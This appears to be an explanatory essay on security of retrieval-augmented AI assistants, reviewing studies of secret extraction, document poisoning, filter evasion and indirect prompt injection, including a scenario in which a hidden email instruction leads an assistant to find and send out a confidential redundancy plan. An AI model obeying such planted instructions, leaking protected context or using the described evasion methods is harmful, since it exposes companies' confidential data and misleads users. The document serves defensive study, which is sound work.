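In January and February 2026, a bug in Microsoft 365 Copilot (CW1226324) let the assistant process emails with confidentiality labels, even though companies had set policies to prevent it. Microsoft said that nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. Both can be true because the policies restricted what Copilot could process, while Microsoft's statement was about what users could see.

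A person's permission to read an email is separate from Copilot's permission to process it. Copilot retrieves only content that its user can already open, so if a director asks about a redundancy plan and Copilot summarises a labelled email from the director's own mailbox, no new person has read the email. But the company may have decided that no AI system should process such emails, whoever asks.

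The formal condition can express the difference. If B is the set of documents that the assistant may process, a company with both kinds of rule requires

R(q,u) ⊆ A(u) ∩ B for every q.

According to Microsoft, every email that Copilot retrieved was in A(u). Some were outside B, so the system violated the company's policy even though it stayed within each user's access rights. Testing only whether the sales employee can retrieve the director's emails would not have detected this violation.

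A company can have good reasons for the second rule. A summary that the director saves or passes on may not keep the label. Laws or contracts may also restrict which systems can handle the text. Microsoft's statement settles whether the bug let anyone read other people's emails, but not whether a company broke a promise about where its confidential text would go.

This was a failure of the retrieval layer, because a rule that should have kept the emails out of the context didn't. The model may have summarised them accurately and followed every instruction it received. Retraining it to disclose less would not have fixed the rule.

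## Can a model withhold text that is already in its context?

A restricted document can reach the model because a filter failed, or because the user is allowed to use it only for some purposes. Any remaining protection then depends on the model and on checks of its answers.

If a chunk of the personnel file is in the context, the model could leak it in three ways. It could copy the wording, for instance by quoting the paragraph about the northern office. It could state a fact in new words, such as that four sales jobs will end in June. It could also reveal only that the file exists, as a reply like "I can't discuss the redundancy plan" would. A defence can prevent one of these outcomes and barely affect the others. A publisher that licenses its articles to an assistant worries mainly about copying. A company planning redundancies worries about the facts, and staff who learn that a plan exists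 already know much of what the company wanted to hide.

### Three questions to a guarded model

Liu and colleagues measured all three outcomes on the 192 documents they also used to test missing labels. People wrote three questions about facts in each document, and the attacker never saw these questions. A fact counted as recovered if the assistant's replies contained the exact answer. The study used four small open models: Qwen3-8B as the main model, Phi-4-14B as a check, and Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B for further comparison.

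The main defences were:

- an access filter, which ran before the model
- a similarity threshold, which dropped retrieved documents whose cosine with the question was below 0.5
- a summary prompt, which told the model to answer briefly in its own words
- an output guard, which deleted any run of eight tokens (words or pieces of words) that also appeared in a protected document, ignoring superficial differences in formatting

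*Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) explains why such defences might work. Requests designed to extract as much text as possible often don't closely resemble any document, so a similarity threshold discards what they retrieve. A summary limited to what the question needs gives the attacker little or nothing. Both arguments fail if the attacker's requests look like ordinary questions.

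Liu and colleagues' attacker had the same access as an ordinary user and could ask three questions, choosing each one after seeing what the assistant had answered, refused or deleted. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B on 40 documents that the user had no right to quote. The copying figures include disguised text that the attacker could restore to its original form.

| Defence | Copied 20 tokens in a row | Hidden facts recovered | Source document identified |
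|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5% | 60.0% | 25.0% |
| Output guard | 0.0% | 48.3% | 42.5% |
| Summary prompt and guard | 0.0% | 39.2% | 40.0% |
| Access filter and guard | 0.0% | 22.5% | 20.0% |
| All three | 0.0% | 27.5% | 30.0% |

The guard stopped the model from copying long passages but protected few facts. With the guard on, the attacker had recovered 3.3% of the hidden facts after one question, 5.0% after two and 48.3% after three, so a test that stopped at two questions would have missed most of the leakage.

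The guard fails to protect facts because it compares wording. Suppose the personnel file says, "The company will close the northern office on 30 June and end the four sales posts based there." The answer "Four salespeople in the north will lose their jobs this summer" reveals the plan but shares no run of eight tokens with the file. A guard that deleted matching runs of two or three tokens would catch more, but it would also delete ordinary phrases from most answers.

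The access filter protected more facts because it kept some documents out of the context. Recovery didn't fall to zero, probably because the user could still ask about some of the documents the assistant wasn't supposed to quote.

Some of the recovered facts may have come from the model's training. With the guard on, the attacker recovered 62.7% of the facts from Wikipedia articles but only 24.4% of those from scientific papers. Qwen3-8B had probably learned many of the Wikipedia facts in training, which it could not have done with a company's unpublished plans.

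The guard's effect also varied by model when human readers judged whether individual answers revealed a substantial part of the source. With the guard, the share of answers that did fell from 66.7% to 38.9% for Phi-4 and from 33.3% to zero for Qwen3-8B. Each percentage is based on only 18 answers, but the Qwen3-8B result suggests that the guard can protect facts reasonably well when nobody asks a follow-up question.

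Liu and colleagues also tested the simplest form of model-side enforcement, a prompt telling the model not to reveal raw database text or facts found only there. The attacker in this test could ask seven questions. To exclude facts the model could produce without the document, the researchers subtracted the share of facts the attacker recovered when the document was missing from the share recovered when it was present. The prompt did not clearly reduce this difference for any of the four models. Adding the prompt changed it from 43.3 to 45.8 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and from 40.4 to 39.6 for Phi-4.

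### Revealing that a document exists

Rephrasing an answer does little to hide its source. When the attacker asked for detailed paraphrases, a program matched 87.5% of Qwen3-8B's answers to the right source among 96 documents without the guard, and 78.1% with it. For Phi-4, it matched 90.6% with or without the guard.

These rates overstate what the answers reveal, because a question alone often identifies its source. In a related test on Wikipedia articles, the question alone identified the source 77.5% of the time, and the answer identified it 97.5% of the time. For scientific papers, the rates were 20.0% and 40.0%. The answer therefore added about 20 percentage points in each case.

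Someone who already has a copy of a document may want to confirm that it is in the collection. In one study that Liu and colleagues review, adding randomness at the retrieval layer, when the searchable store was built, reduced the attacker's accuracy from 70.2% to 53.6%, where guessing would give 50%. The system's accuracy on its normal task fell by 2.6%. The model layer could help by giving the same reply, such as "I found nothing on that", whether a document is forbidden or missing, but users with a good reason to request access would then not know what to ask for.

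### Two hundred questions

*LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) allowed attackers many more questions. It tested six published attacks, with 200 questions each, on four collections ranging from 3,633 medical documents to 577,401 Enron emails. The attacker could only ask questions and read the answers. The paper measured leakage as the number of different chunks largely reproduced in the answers, divided by the maximum number that 200 questions could retrieve.

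They found that leakage is approximately a product:

leakage ≈ coverage × trigger rate

Coverage is the share of that maximum that the search retrieves. The trigger rate is the share of questions for which the model reproduces a retrieved chunk. In the most successful attack on GPT-5.1 with the Enron emails, coverage was 85.7% and the trigger rate was 99.0%. Their product is 84.8%, and the measured leakage was 83.2%. Coverage depends on the retrieval layer and the trigger rate depends on the model, so a company can reduce this kind of leakage by improving either component.

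Even with leakage of 83.2%, an attacker who asks 200 questions may retrieve well under 1% of the emails. But in a longer run of one attack, coverage rose from 30.4% after 500 questions to 83.7% after 6,000, so a company has good reason to limit how many questions each user can ask.

Zhang and colleagues also measured the effect of three common additions to the search. A rewriter, which turns each question into several variants, raised coverage and helped even poorly designed attacks retrieve a wide range of text. A reranker made no clear difference. A summariser, which condenses the chunks before the model answers, reduced leakage considerably but made the answers less faithful to the documents. Among the systems tested, those with more faithful answers tended to leak more.

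The summariser's measured benefit may come mostly from rewording the text, because *LeakDojo* counts a chunk as leaked only if more than half of its text reappears in the same order. In Liu and colleagues' seven-question test, the summary prompt reduced long copying by 29–43 percentage points but had no clear overall effect on whether exact answers could be recovered. It did make answers of four or more tokens harder to recover from Qwen3-8B and Phi-4.

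How much a model leaked depended on the attack. On the Enron emails, one attack triggered copying for 84.5% of questions with GPT-5.1 but 0.2% with DeepSeek-V3. Another triggered it for 4.0% with GPT-5.1 and 97.3% with DeepSeek-V3. A company that tried only one of these attacks would badly misjudge one of the models. Under the most successful of the six attacks, each of the six main models leaked at least 64% of the maximum from the emails. Models that were better at following instructions also tended to leak more (correlation 0.58), which makes sense because a request to repeat the documents is an instruction.

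A separate model that screened questions for bad intent worked well against these attacks. On a financial collection with DeepSeek-V3, it reduced one attack's leakage from 57.5% to 0.2%. But when Zhang and colleagues disguised the requests as ordinary tasks, leakage rose to as much as 59.6%. With an added check for copied text in the output, leakage was still as high as 30.0%.

### Picking out the private sentences

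An assistant's answer often mixes facts from documents with general knowledge, so an attacker may not know which sentences came from the documents. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Privacy Extraction from Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems by Exploiting Knowledge Asymmetry*, tried to identify those sentences. For each document collection, they sent 30 questions to both a RAG system and an ordinary language model without the documents, then used a program to compare the answers. A sentence with no counterpart in the ordinary model's answer probably came from a document.

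The program recognised 91–96% of the document-based sentences in the answers for collections on a single subject and 77–88% for a mixed one. These figures do not measure how much of the database the attacker stole. The test sets were also small. For example, a reported 93.55% is what 29 correct out of 31 would give.

The researchers also trained the program on sentences they had labelled by checking the retrieved text. An outsider can't see that text, so a real attacker would probably have to train the program on a separate system first. Still, the results suggest that surrounding a secret with general information doesn't hide it well.

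### Newer models and hidden signals

The main *LeakDojo* tests used no defences. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) told eight commercial models to protect a number in their context. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all from 2026. The experiment involved no document search, but the models had the same task of withholding something they had been given. They refused all 160 direct requests for the number.

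The researchers then asked the models for harmless things, such as lists of numbers, and trained a small model to guess the secret from the replies. With the most revealing kinds of request, the small model recovered every two-digit secret in the test from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It recovered 82% of four-digit secrets from Claude Opus 4.6, where a random guess would be right once in 10,000. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast had no measurable leakage for secrets of four or more digits.

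Fairoze and colleagues suggest that models give a secret away by avoiding it. Suppose a model's secret is 47, and it writes 1,000 two-digit numbers at random but never writes 47. Any other number has only about a 0.004% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) of being missing from the list, so the missing number reveals the secret. Real models avoid their secrets less completely and choose other numbers less evenly, so an attacker needs a trained program to find the pattern. Stronger warnings can make the pattern easier to find. With a one-line instruction, the program guessed Claude Opus 4.6's digits no better than chance, but with a long confidentiality policy it got 64% of them right.

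The attack works only if the attacker knows how long the number is and can practise on the same model, and if the instruction names the value to protect. Open-ended writing revealed almost nothing about the numbers. But a short secret, such as the number of jobs a company plans to cut, might still be at risk.

Fairoze and colleagues had even more success with a more active attack, using trial and error to develop requests that made personal assistants encode a nine-digit Social Security number in their output. They recovered the whole number in 52 of 70 trials with Claude Opus 4.6 and 29 of 70 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither model had revealed it in 350 direct requests.

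A model can also leak a secret word without writing it. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave seven models a secret word, told them not to reveal it and asked for a short story. The word never appeared in the stories, but a second model, given the word and two stories, picked the matching story up to 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When told to avoid anything associated with the word, most models wrote so far from the subject that the second model usually picked the wrong story, which is also a clue. The word did not leak when the models wrote short jokes instead of stories.

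Holtzman and West describe a financial assistant that must not mention its company's cash shortage but uses phrases about running out of money in an unrelated report. The human resources manager's note to the sales department could hint at withheld information in the same way, even if it names nobody.

Results from small open models carry over only partly to larger ones. The output guard's weakness should carry over, since a better model can rephrase a fact more easily. The 48.3% figure comes from one small model and one attacker, and there is no good reason to expect it elsewhere. The confidentiality prompt's failure probably understates how well newer models resist direct requests, which Fairoze and colleagues' models refused every time. Tests on small models can also miss subtler leaks that appear in larger ones. In Holtzman and West's test, Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters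 showed no detectable leakage, but the guesser was right 84% of the time with the 70-billion version.

### What withholding costs

The output guard barely affected answers to ordinary questions, lowering Qwen3-8B's F1 score from 0.349 to 0.346. The similarity threshold harmed those answers more. In the seven-question test it reduced the share of facts recovered from Qwen3-8B from 42.5% to 32.5%, but it also removed useful documents, so the model's score for including the right answer to ordinary questions fell by 11.5 points.

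The summary prompt's effect on answer quality is harder to judge. It lowered F1 by 4 to 8 points out of 100, depending on the model, but F1 penalises long answers even when they are correct. Asking Qwen3-8B for short answers raised its F1 from 18.9 to 46.8 with the same documents. On a measure less sensitive to length, the summary prompt had no clear effect on Qwen3-8B but lowered Qwen2.5-3B's score by 23 points.

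Other studies that Liu and colleagues review found larger losses. In one, a distance threshold eliminated copying but lowered the answer-quality score from 0.39 to 0.13. In another, replacing names and other identifying details lost up to 35% of the relevant search results and still left some private information in the answers. Protection can also vary by language. A filter that stopped leaks from English requests let 7.5% through in Arabic and 17.5% in Swahili.

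### When refusal is enough

Supporters of model-side enforcement can reply that most people who come across a restricted chunk weren't looking for it. The sales employee asked an innocent question and may never ask another. If the filter has failed, a model that declines to discuss the personnel file may well prevent the leak. Two results support this argument. The newer models withstood every direct request, and Liu and colleagues' attacker recovered only 3.3% with one question.

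Refusal is also useful where access filters can't help, as with the human resources manager's note. If the manager reads the draft before sending it, the model only has to catch most mistakes.

A model's refusal is not enough to stop someone who keeps trying. A suspicious employee can ask three questions, and an outsider with a stolen account can automate hundreds. Refusal is also weak protection if the assistant sends its answers to other people without review, or if the document's existence is secret. One successful attempt would expose the redundancy plan, so the company should keep the file out of the sales employee's context even if its model has refused every test request.

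## Is a poisoned answer a fault of the index or of the model?

Some harmful answers are false but reveal no secrets, as when a model repeats the wiki page's false claim about the sales team closing in March. That answer reached the sales employee because the index accepted the page, the search ranked it highly, and the model treated its claim as fact. A company that wants to prevent the next false answer could start at any of these points.

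### Two conditions for a false answer

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) derives two conditions that a planted passage must meet. The search must return the passage for the attacker's target question (the retrieval condition), and the model must then give the attacker's answer (the generation condition). The paper first appeared in February 2024, and its attack is now the most cited poisoning attack in the field.

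Because the attacker needs both, the success rate is a product:

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(adopted | retrieved)

P(retrieved) is the probability that the search returns the planted passage, and P(adopted | retrieved) is the probability that the model gives the false answer once it has the passage. Suppose the search returns the false wiki page for 80% of questions about the future of the sales team, and the model repeats the page's claim in 60% of those cases. Then 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of the questions get the false answer.

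If engineers change the search so that it returns the page half as often, the success rate falls to 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If they halve the adoption rate instead, it falls to 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. Someone who knows only the total can't tell which layer changed. The original 48% is also ambiguous, because a search that returns the page half the time and a model that repeats it 96% of the time would produce the same rate.

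In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou and colleagues' comparison attacks on a Wikipedia collection show that an attacker gains little from passages that can only get retrieved or only steer the model. Planted passages that contained only the question filled the search results every time, but the attack succeeded for 3% of questions. Passages designed to steer the model, without regard to the search, never appeared in the results, and that attack succeeded for 2%.

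That 2% can't have come from the planted passages, so the model must have given the same wrong answer without them. The full formula therefore has another term:

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(adopted | retrieved) + P(not retrieved) × P(same wrong answer | not retrieved)

The added term is usually small. In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) planted one plainly written false passage for each of 921 questions. An ordinary RAG system retrieved the passage for about 61.5% of the questions and adopted its claim for 52.1% of those. The product of these two rates is 32.0%, close to the measured success rate of 32.8%.

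### From five planted passages to one

In their main test, Zou and colleagues planted five passages for each of 100 questions, in collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. The attacker could not read the collection or query the model or the search system. With PaLM 2, a Google model of the time, the attack succeeded for 91–99% of the questions, depending on the collection.

Those figures are now mainly of historical interest. The models are old, and the five planted passages usually took up all or nearly all of the five search results. As Korn points out, such a test measures whether a model follows a context that the attacker dominates. It shows little about how the model handles disagreement between sources.

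Attacks since 2025 often need only one document. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), a successor to *PoisonedRAG*, limits the attacker to one text per question, and Korn reports success rates of 95% and 97% for two versions of the attack on Wikipedia questions. In *One Shot Dominance*, Chang, Li and colleagues also use one document and target more complex questions. In *ToxicRAG* (2026), Lu, Li and colleagues report success rates of 61–91% with one document per question. However, they used small open models, tested no defences and searched only 115–127 genuine passages in one collection and 200 in another. In their largest collection, with 9,139 passages, the rate was 61–63%.

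The size of the index matters because genuine documents compete with planted ones for places in the search results. *Poisoning the Neighborhood* (Chen, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested passages made with Zou and colleagues' method on questions the attacker had not seen. The search returned at least one planted passage for 90.8% of these questions with 10,000 documents in the index, but for only 9.6% with 100,000. For questions the attacker knew in advance, the rate was 100%. The paper's own attack, which targets a whole topic, kept retrieval above 72% in an index of two million documents. It succeeded at most 31.29% of the time, so the model seems to have adopted the claim in fewer than half of the cases where it received a planted document.

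This offers a company only limited reassurance, because its wiki may hold 10,000 pages rather than two million, and an employee who plants a page about job losses can easily guess what colleagues will ask.

*Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) disputes the claim that a single planted passage is enough to poison an answer, and argues that well-built systems are much more robust than earlier work suggested. Korn's results help explain the disagreement, because whether one passage succeeded depended heavily on the system around the model.

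### One model in four designs

Korn used the same model, GPT-5-mini, in four designs. The ordinary design searched once and gave the model ten passages. Another let the model search again and open individual documents before answering. A debate design gave one passage to each of ten copies of the model and had them debate the answer. In the recursive design, the model wrote small programs to filter and compare a much larger set of passages, typically about 2,600.

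Each question had one planted passage. The plain version stated the false answer in ordinary prose. The crafted version, based on the 2025 one-document attack, closely matched the question and was written to discredit the sources that supported the right answer. The search returned the crafted passage almost every time. The success rates in the table count only questions that the design had answered correctly without an attack and for which it had the planted passage.

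| Design | Correct without attack | Success of plain passage | Success of crafted passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 92.0% | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| Repeated search | 92.4% | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| Debate | 56.6% | 44.7% | 45.5% |
| Recursive reading | 91.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% |

With the model held constant, the crafted passage's success rate ranged from 24.4% to 81.9%. This rate therefore depends not only on the model but also on how many genuine passages accompany the false one and whether the system lets the model compare them.

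Korn also examined why the crafted passage did better than the plain one. When both passages reached the model, any difference in success had to come from the text, and Korn attributed the rest of the gap to retrieval. In the ordinary design, the crafted passage gained 50.2 percentage points over all questions, 32.2 from its wording and 18.0 from better retrieval. In the debate design, the whole gain of 17.7 points came from retrieval. A better search filter would have removed the crafted passage's advantage in the debate design, but the debaters would still have accepted about half of the plain falsehoods they received.

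The recursive design may have done well because the model reasoned better or because the planted passage had less influence among 2,600 genuine passages than among nine, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. The design was also slow, taking a median of 79.5 seconds per question, compared with 6.4 for the ordinary design and 11.0 for repeated search. The debate design gave no definite answer to 41.4% of questions even without a planted passage, which makes it hard to recommend in this form.

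### Keeping false documents out of the index

Liu and colleagues group defences against poisoning by whether they act when documents enter the index, during retrieval or during generation. Stopping a false document before it enters the index takes the least work, because the document then can't affect any answer.

One kind of admission filter screens for hubs, which are documents whose embeddings lie close to those of many unrelated questions. An attacker who plants a hub can influence a large share of answers. In *Coverage Is Not Containment*, Pathak and Sharma (2026) examined such a filter, which they had proposed in earlier work. The filter compares each new document with 5,570 sample questions and rejects the document if it would appear among the top results for too many of them.

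An attack then got around hub detection, which looks for documents that match many unrelated questions, by planting ten documents aimed at one question. Each was relevant to little else, so none looked like a hub. In an index of 100,000 documents, the ten took all ten places in the results. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, gave the planted claim for 88% of the target questions, and never did so without the planted documents.

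Checking uploads in groups helped only partly. A test for bursts of near-identical documents caught the simplest version of the attack, but the attacker could evade it by making the documents less alike. With the best combination of group tests, an average of 4.5 planted documents still reached the top ten. Pathak and Sharma also trained a classifier on thousands of genuine and hostile batches. It easily distinguished the attack from genuine uploads on well-covered subjects, but did no better than chance when the genuine uploads concerned niche subjects in the same region of the embedding space. At a setting that blocked 1% of genuine uploads, it caught 4.2% of attacks.

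They also prove a limit on filters of this kind:

detection rate − false-positive rate ≤ TV(A, B)

A is the distribution of hostile batches, and B is the distribution of genuine ones. TV is the total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that A and B give to any one event. It ranges from 0 to 1. If TV were 0.05, a filter that blocked 1% of genuine batches could catch at most 6% of hostile ones.

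The inequality is sound, but it restricts a filter only if the distance is small. Pathak and Sharma infer a small distance from their classifier's failure to separate the batches, but this inference is weaker than they suggest because a better method might still separate them. They also made the comparison difficult by moving the embeddings of real documents into the region the attack uses, so the result does not show how often a company receives real documents that fall in that region.

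The proof covers only filters that work from the embeddings of new documents and a set of sample questions. It does not cover a program that reads the new wiki page and compares its claim with the company's published plans, or a check on who wrote the page. Pathak and Sharma did try one text-based test, but it flagged none of their false documents because it looks for unnatural wording and the documents were fluent.

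### Changing the search

Once people start asking questions, the system can track which questions retrieve each document, information that an admission filter lacks. Pathak and Sharma built a detector that flags a set of results if the documents are recent and few different questions retrieve them. Many different questions usually retrieve a genuine batch of new documents on a subject, but almost none apart from the target question retrieved the documents they planted. In a test with 300 targets, the detector caught all the attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. The admission classifier had caught 4.2% at the same false-positive rate.

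They accept that an attacker could defeat it by waiting until the documents are no longer recent, asking fake questions or choosing a popular subject. The false wiki page is about a popular subject. Half the sales department may ask about the department's future in the week the page appears, so the page would look like something staff wanted to know about.

Another option is to combine vector search with keyword search. *Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) tested this against an attack that needs two planted documents to be retrieved together. In a collection of 67,941 questions and answers about computer security, vector search returned both documents in 19 of 50 attacks. The combined search returned both in none of them, because text tuned to the embedding model scored poorly on keywords. When the attacker tuned the documents for both kinds of search, they were retrieved together in 20–44%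 of attempts on a smaller sample.

The defence also depended on the collection. In a sample of Wikipedia, both planted documents appeared every time, with or without keyword search. Thornton counted these attacks as failures because the documents also appeared for harmless questions, where someone might notice them. But a person who received the planted text would probably still consider the search a failure. An ordinary false page also needs no special tuning. Keyword search would rank the wiki announcement highly because it uses the words "sales team" and "close" to describe its subject.

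Thornton measured the model's part separately by giving five models the planted documents directly. The share of answers that passed on the dangerous advice ranged from 46.7% for GPT-5.3 to 93.3% for Llama 4. Each model was tested on only 15 scenarios, so these shares represent 7 and 14 answers, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the choice of model matters even when the search returns planted documents.

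### Screening passages before the model reads them

Many defences check retrieved passages just before they reach the model, and their developers often report detecting almost every planted passage. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, argue that such results often reflect how researchers built the planted passages, and that the usual measure can hide a filter's failure.

#### A good ranking and a useless threshold

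A screening filter typically scores each passage by how suspicious it looks. A common summary of these scores is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen planted passage scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one, with ties counting as half. A filter that ranks perfectly has an AUROC of 1, and one that scores at random has 0.5.

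AUROC measures only how well the filter ranks planted passages above genuine ones. To use the filter, an engineer must choose a threshold and block every passage that scores above it. The miss rate is the share of planted passages that get through, and the false-positive rate is the share of genuine passages that are blocked.

Suppose a filter gives three genuine passages scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and two planted ones scores of 0.8 and 0.9. AUROC is 1, and a threshold of 0.5 blocks only the planted passages. An attacker then rewrites the planted passages, and their scores fall to 0.35 and 0.4. Both still score higher than every genuine passage, so AUROC is still 1, but the filter now lets both through. The engineer could lower the threshold, but only after discovering that the scores had changed. In a large collection, a lower threshold would also block more genuine passages.

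#### Removing the question from the planted text

The program Zou and colleagues released puts the target question, word for word, at the start of every planted passage. Genuine documents rarely contain a user's exact question, so a filter can score well by detecting the question without assessing whether the passage is false. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted only the question from the original planted passages, the search still returned 93% of them.

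They tested ten defences, including their own version of RAGuard, a published filter that looks for odd wording and for passages unusually similar to the question. RAGuard's AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.758, and its miss rate rose from 19.1% to 76.3%. The table compares RAGuard with other filters on the same Wikipedia passages. The last row is a program that only checks for the question's exact words, not a real defence.

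| Filter | Missed, question included | Missed, question removed | Genuine passages blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGuard | 19.1% | 76.3% | 6.5% and 6.1% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0.0% | 7.0% | 14.9% and 15.3% |
| RAGDefender | 4.5% | 17.2% | 2.5% and 11.7% |
| Kumar and Sahaym's trained scorer | 1.5% | 11.8% | 1.0% and 1.4% |
| Check for the exact question | 0.0% | 88.2% | 2.5% and 2.3% |

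On the original passages, the simple check made fewer errors of both kinds than RAGuard. Good results on a benchmark that such a simple check can pass are poor evidence that a filter recognises false information.

TrustRAG and RAGDefender lost less because they look for groups of similar passages, and the attack still planted five similar ones per question. Such a group is another feature of the benchmark that a single false wiki page lacks. When Kumar and Sahaym ran TrustRAG's released code on the top five search results, with the question included, it removed every passage for 84 of 100 questions, which blocked the falsehood but left the model with no retrieved text to answer from.

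Kumar and Sahaym's own scorer was the filter whose ranking held up. They first tested it on planted medical passages that were much shorter than the genuine ones, and it missed none. When they padded the planted passages to a normal length with shuffled words, AUROC was still 0.953, but the scorer missed 98.6% of them at the working threshold, a failure that AUROC alone would not reveal. Resetting the threshold to allow 5% false positives reduced the miss rate to 32.1%. The scorer had learned to treat short passages as suspicious, so padding made the planted ones look safe.

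Removing the question and also padding the passages reduced the scorer's ranking to chance, which no threshold could repair. However, the search then returned only 18% of the planted medical passages. A stronger attack changed only the key fact in genuine passages and then matched their length. In the medical collection, the scorer missed every such passage, and the search returned 95.8% of them. An employee can do much the same thing without any technical skill by changing one date on an existing wiki page.

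#### What published tests left out

Kumar and Sahaym examined 21 published evaluations of defences. At least 8 used planted passages that contained the target question. In another 5, unusual length or repetition could reveal which passages were planted. For 6, the publications did not contain enough information to tell.

Twelve of the 21 gave no false-positive rate at the setting the defence would use in practice, and a miss rate means little without one. On a financial collection, TrustRAG missed 0.9% of planted passages but also blocked 66.5% of the genuine ones. A company that installed it because of the low miss rate would find that its assistant could no longer answer most questions from the company's own documents.

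The study has limits. Each result rests on 40 questions, the collections hold 21,000 to 34,000 documents, and most of the defences are the researchers' versions rather than the originals. The researchers disclose that an error in one of those versions distorted an earlier draft. They also generated the planted text for three of the four collections. RAGuard's exact miss rates could well differ in another system. The finding about the missing question is more reliable because it comes from the original attack's text with one deliberate change.

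### Outvoting the planted passages

Other defences try to limit the influence of planted passages that do reach the model. RobustRAG has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. A planted passage can corrupt the answer drawn from it, but not the answers drawn from other passages. *Through the Stealth Lens* describes this approach as the state of the art in 2025.

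Separating the passages makes it possible to prove a bound, or certificate. A simple vote illustrates the idea. Suppose that n retrieved passages would each lead the model to the right answer, that all the others yield no answer, and that an attacker can replace any b passages. In the worst case, the right answer keeps n − b votes and the false one gets b. The right answer is certain to win if

n − b > b, or b < n/2

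With ten good passages, the vote withstands four planted ones, whatever they contain. With three good passages it withstands only one, and with a single good passage, none. Unlike a filter's test score, this guarantee also covers wording that nobody has tried yet.

The condition on b is hard to meet. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) notes that RobustRAG assumes genuine passages outnumber malicious ones, and that the extra model calls slow it down. Pathak and Sharma's ten documents took every place in the results, leaving no genuine passages to outvote them.

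In *RAGSentinel*, Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) prove a guarantee for a method that screens passages without generating separate answers. A second model reads the question with and without each passage, and the method measures how the passage changes that model's internal state. It removes the part of the change that all passages share, finds a centre that a minority of outliers can't move far, and keeps the passages closest to it, up to half of the total. The deployed model then answers once, using only those passages.

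The proof again requires that fewer than half of the retrieved passages are planted. It also assumes that genuine passages produce similar changes and that false ones produce clearly different changes. The proof depends heavily on the last assumption, but Quan and colleagues don't claim that every false document satisfies it. They report low attack success in experiments, including against attackers who knew the method but could not query the second model.

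All these bounds protect the majority view, which may be false. The sales employee's question about closure in March might retrieve the false page and nine pages that don't mention the closure. Then n is 0, and the false page determines the answer.

### Who could have known better

Those who blame the index can argue that the model had no way to detect the lie. The announcement was fluent, came from a company-approved source, and concerned a plan that no public training data could contain. The personnel file had been filtered out, so nothing in the context was likely to contradict it. Companies use RAG so that a model will accept new information from their documents, and a model that rejected every unexpected announcement would also reject the genuine ones.

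On this view, the fault may lie before the index, in letting too many people change a page the assistant relies on. The index can match its approved sources exactly and still contain the false page. But restricting that access isn't always possible. *DenialRAG* (2026), another study of single-document attacks, assumes that the defender can't control everything outsiders write to the collection's sources.

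The case for blaming the model is stronger when the retrieved passages contradict each other. Korn chose questions for which the search had found a passage with the right answer, yet in the ordinary design the model still gave the crafted false answer about four times in five. It rarely mentioned the conflict. An automated judge counted 7.5% of that design's answers as both correct and open about the contradiction, and human checks suggested about half of those labels were wrong. The same model did much better when it could search again, so it could evidently weigh the sources.

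A model shouldn't weigh sources by simply counting them, however. Suppose nine old documents give a travel allowance of 40 euros a day and one new policy gives 50. A model that sided with the majority would give employees the wrong figure. Many attacks imitate this situation by presenting a falsehood as an update. The model can report that the documents disagree and name the source of each figure, with its date. A reader who learns that the only source for the reported closure of the sales team is a wiki page edited on Tuesday has a reason to ask a manager before believing it.

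Whether the index or the model is at fault for a poisoned answer depends on what else was in the model's context, which a company can establish only if it records the retrieved passages with each answer. If a genuine document contradicted the poisoned page and the model repeated the false claim anyway, the company should change the model or the design around it. If nothing in the context contradicted the page, a more careful model could at most have named its source, and the main fix is to control who can edit the pages that enter the index.

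## Which layer fails when a retrieved document gives instructions?

A company can restrict who edits its wiki, but anyone who knows an employee's email address can put a document in that employee's mailbox. Assistants such as Microsoft 365 Copilot search mail as well as files, so an outsider's message can reach the model's context. The assistant may then give the user a wrong answer based on a falsehood planted in the message, or carry out an instruction the message contains.

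Suppose an outsider sends the human resources manager an email containing a hidden instruction to find the company's redundancy plan and send it to the outsider. The manager never opens the email, but later asks the assistant to summarise the week's mail, and the search returns the outsider's message with the rest. The model follows the instruction, searches again, finds the plan and sends it.

Both searches satisfy the confidentiality condition R(q,u) ⊆ A(u), because the manager is allowed to read both the email and the personnel file. Yet the outsider gets a file that most of the company's staff can't open, despite having no account and never asking the assistant anything.

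The assistant is a confused deputy, like the graph search in Thornton's experiment, but here an outsider has tricked it into misusing its authority. Thornton fixed the search by limiting it to the user's own permissions, which doesn't help here because the assistant already has only the manager's permissions. The permission check identifies the logged-in user but doesn't establish whether the assistant is following that user's instructions or the outsider's.

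Supporters of early filtering can say that every filter worked and the model then failed. Those who want models to enforce permissions can agree and conclude that developers should train models not to obey instructions in documents. Those who want to secure the whole system reply that some document will always get some model to obey it. They think the company's mistake was letting an assistant that reads outsiders' mail both open the personnel file and send data out.

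### From web pages to EchoLeak

David C dates the term "prompt injection" to 2022 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025. The term describes a flaw in applications that combine the developer's instructions and untrusted text in one prompt, then rely on the answer as if the model had kept the two apart. In 2023 Kai Greshake and colleagues named the indirect form and showed that text on a web page could take control of Bing's chat assistant.

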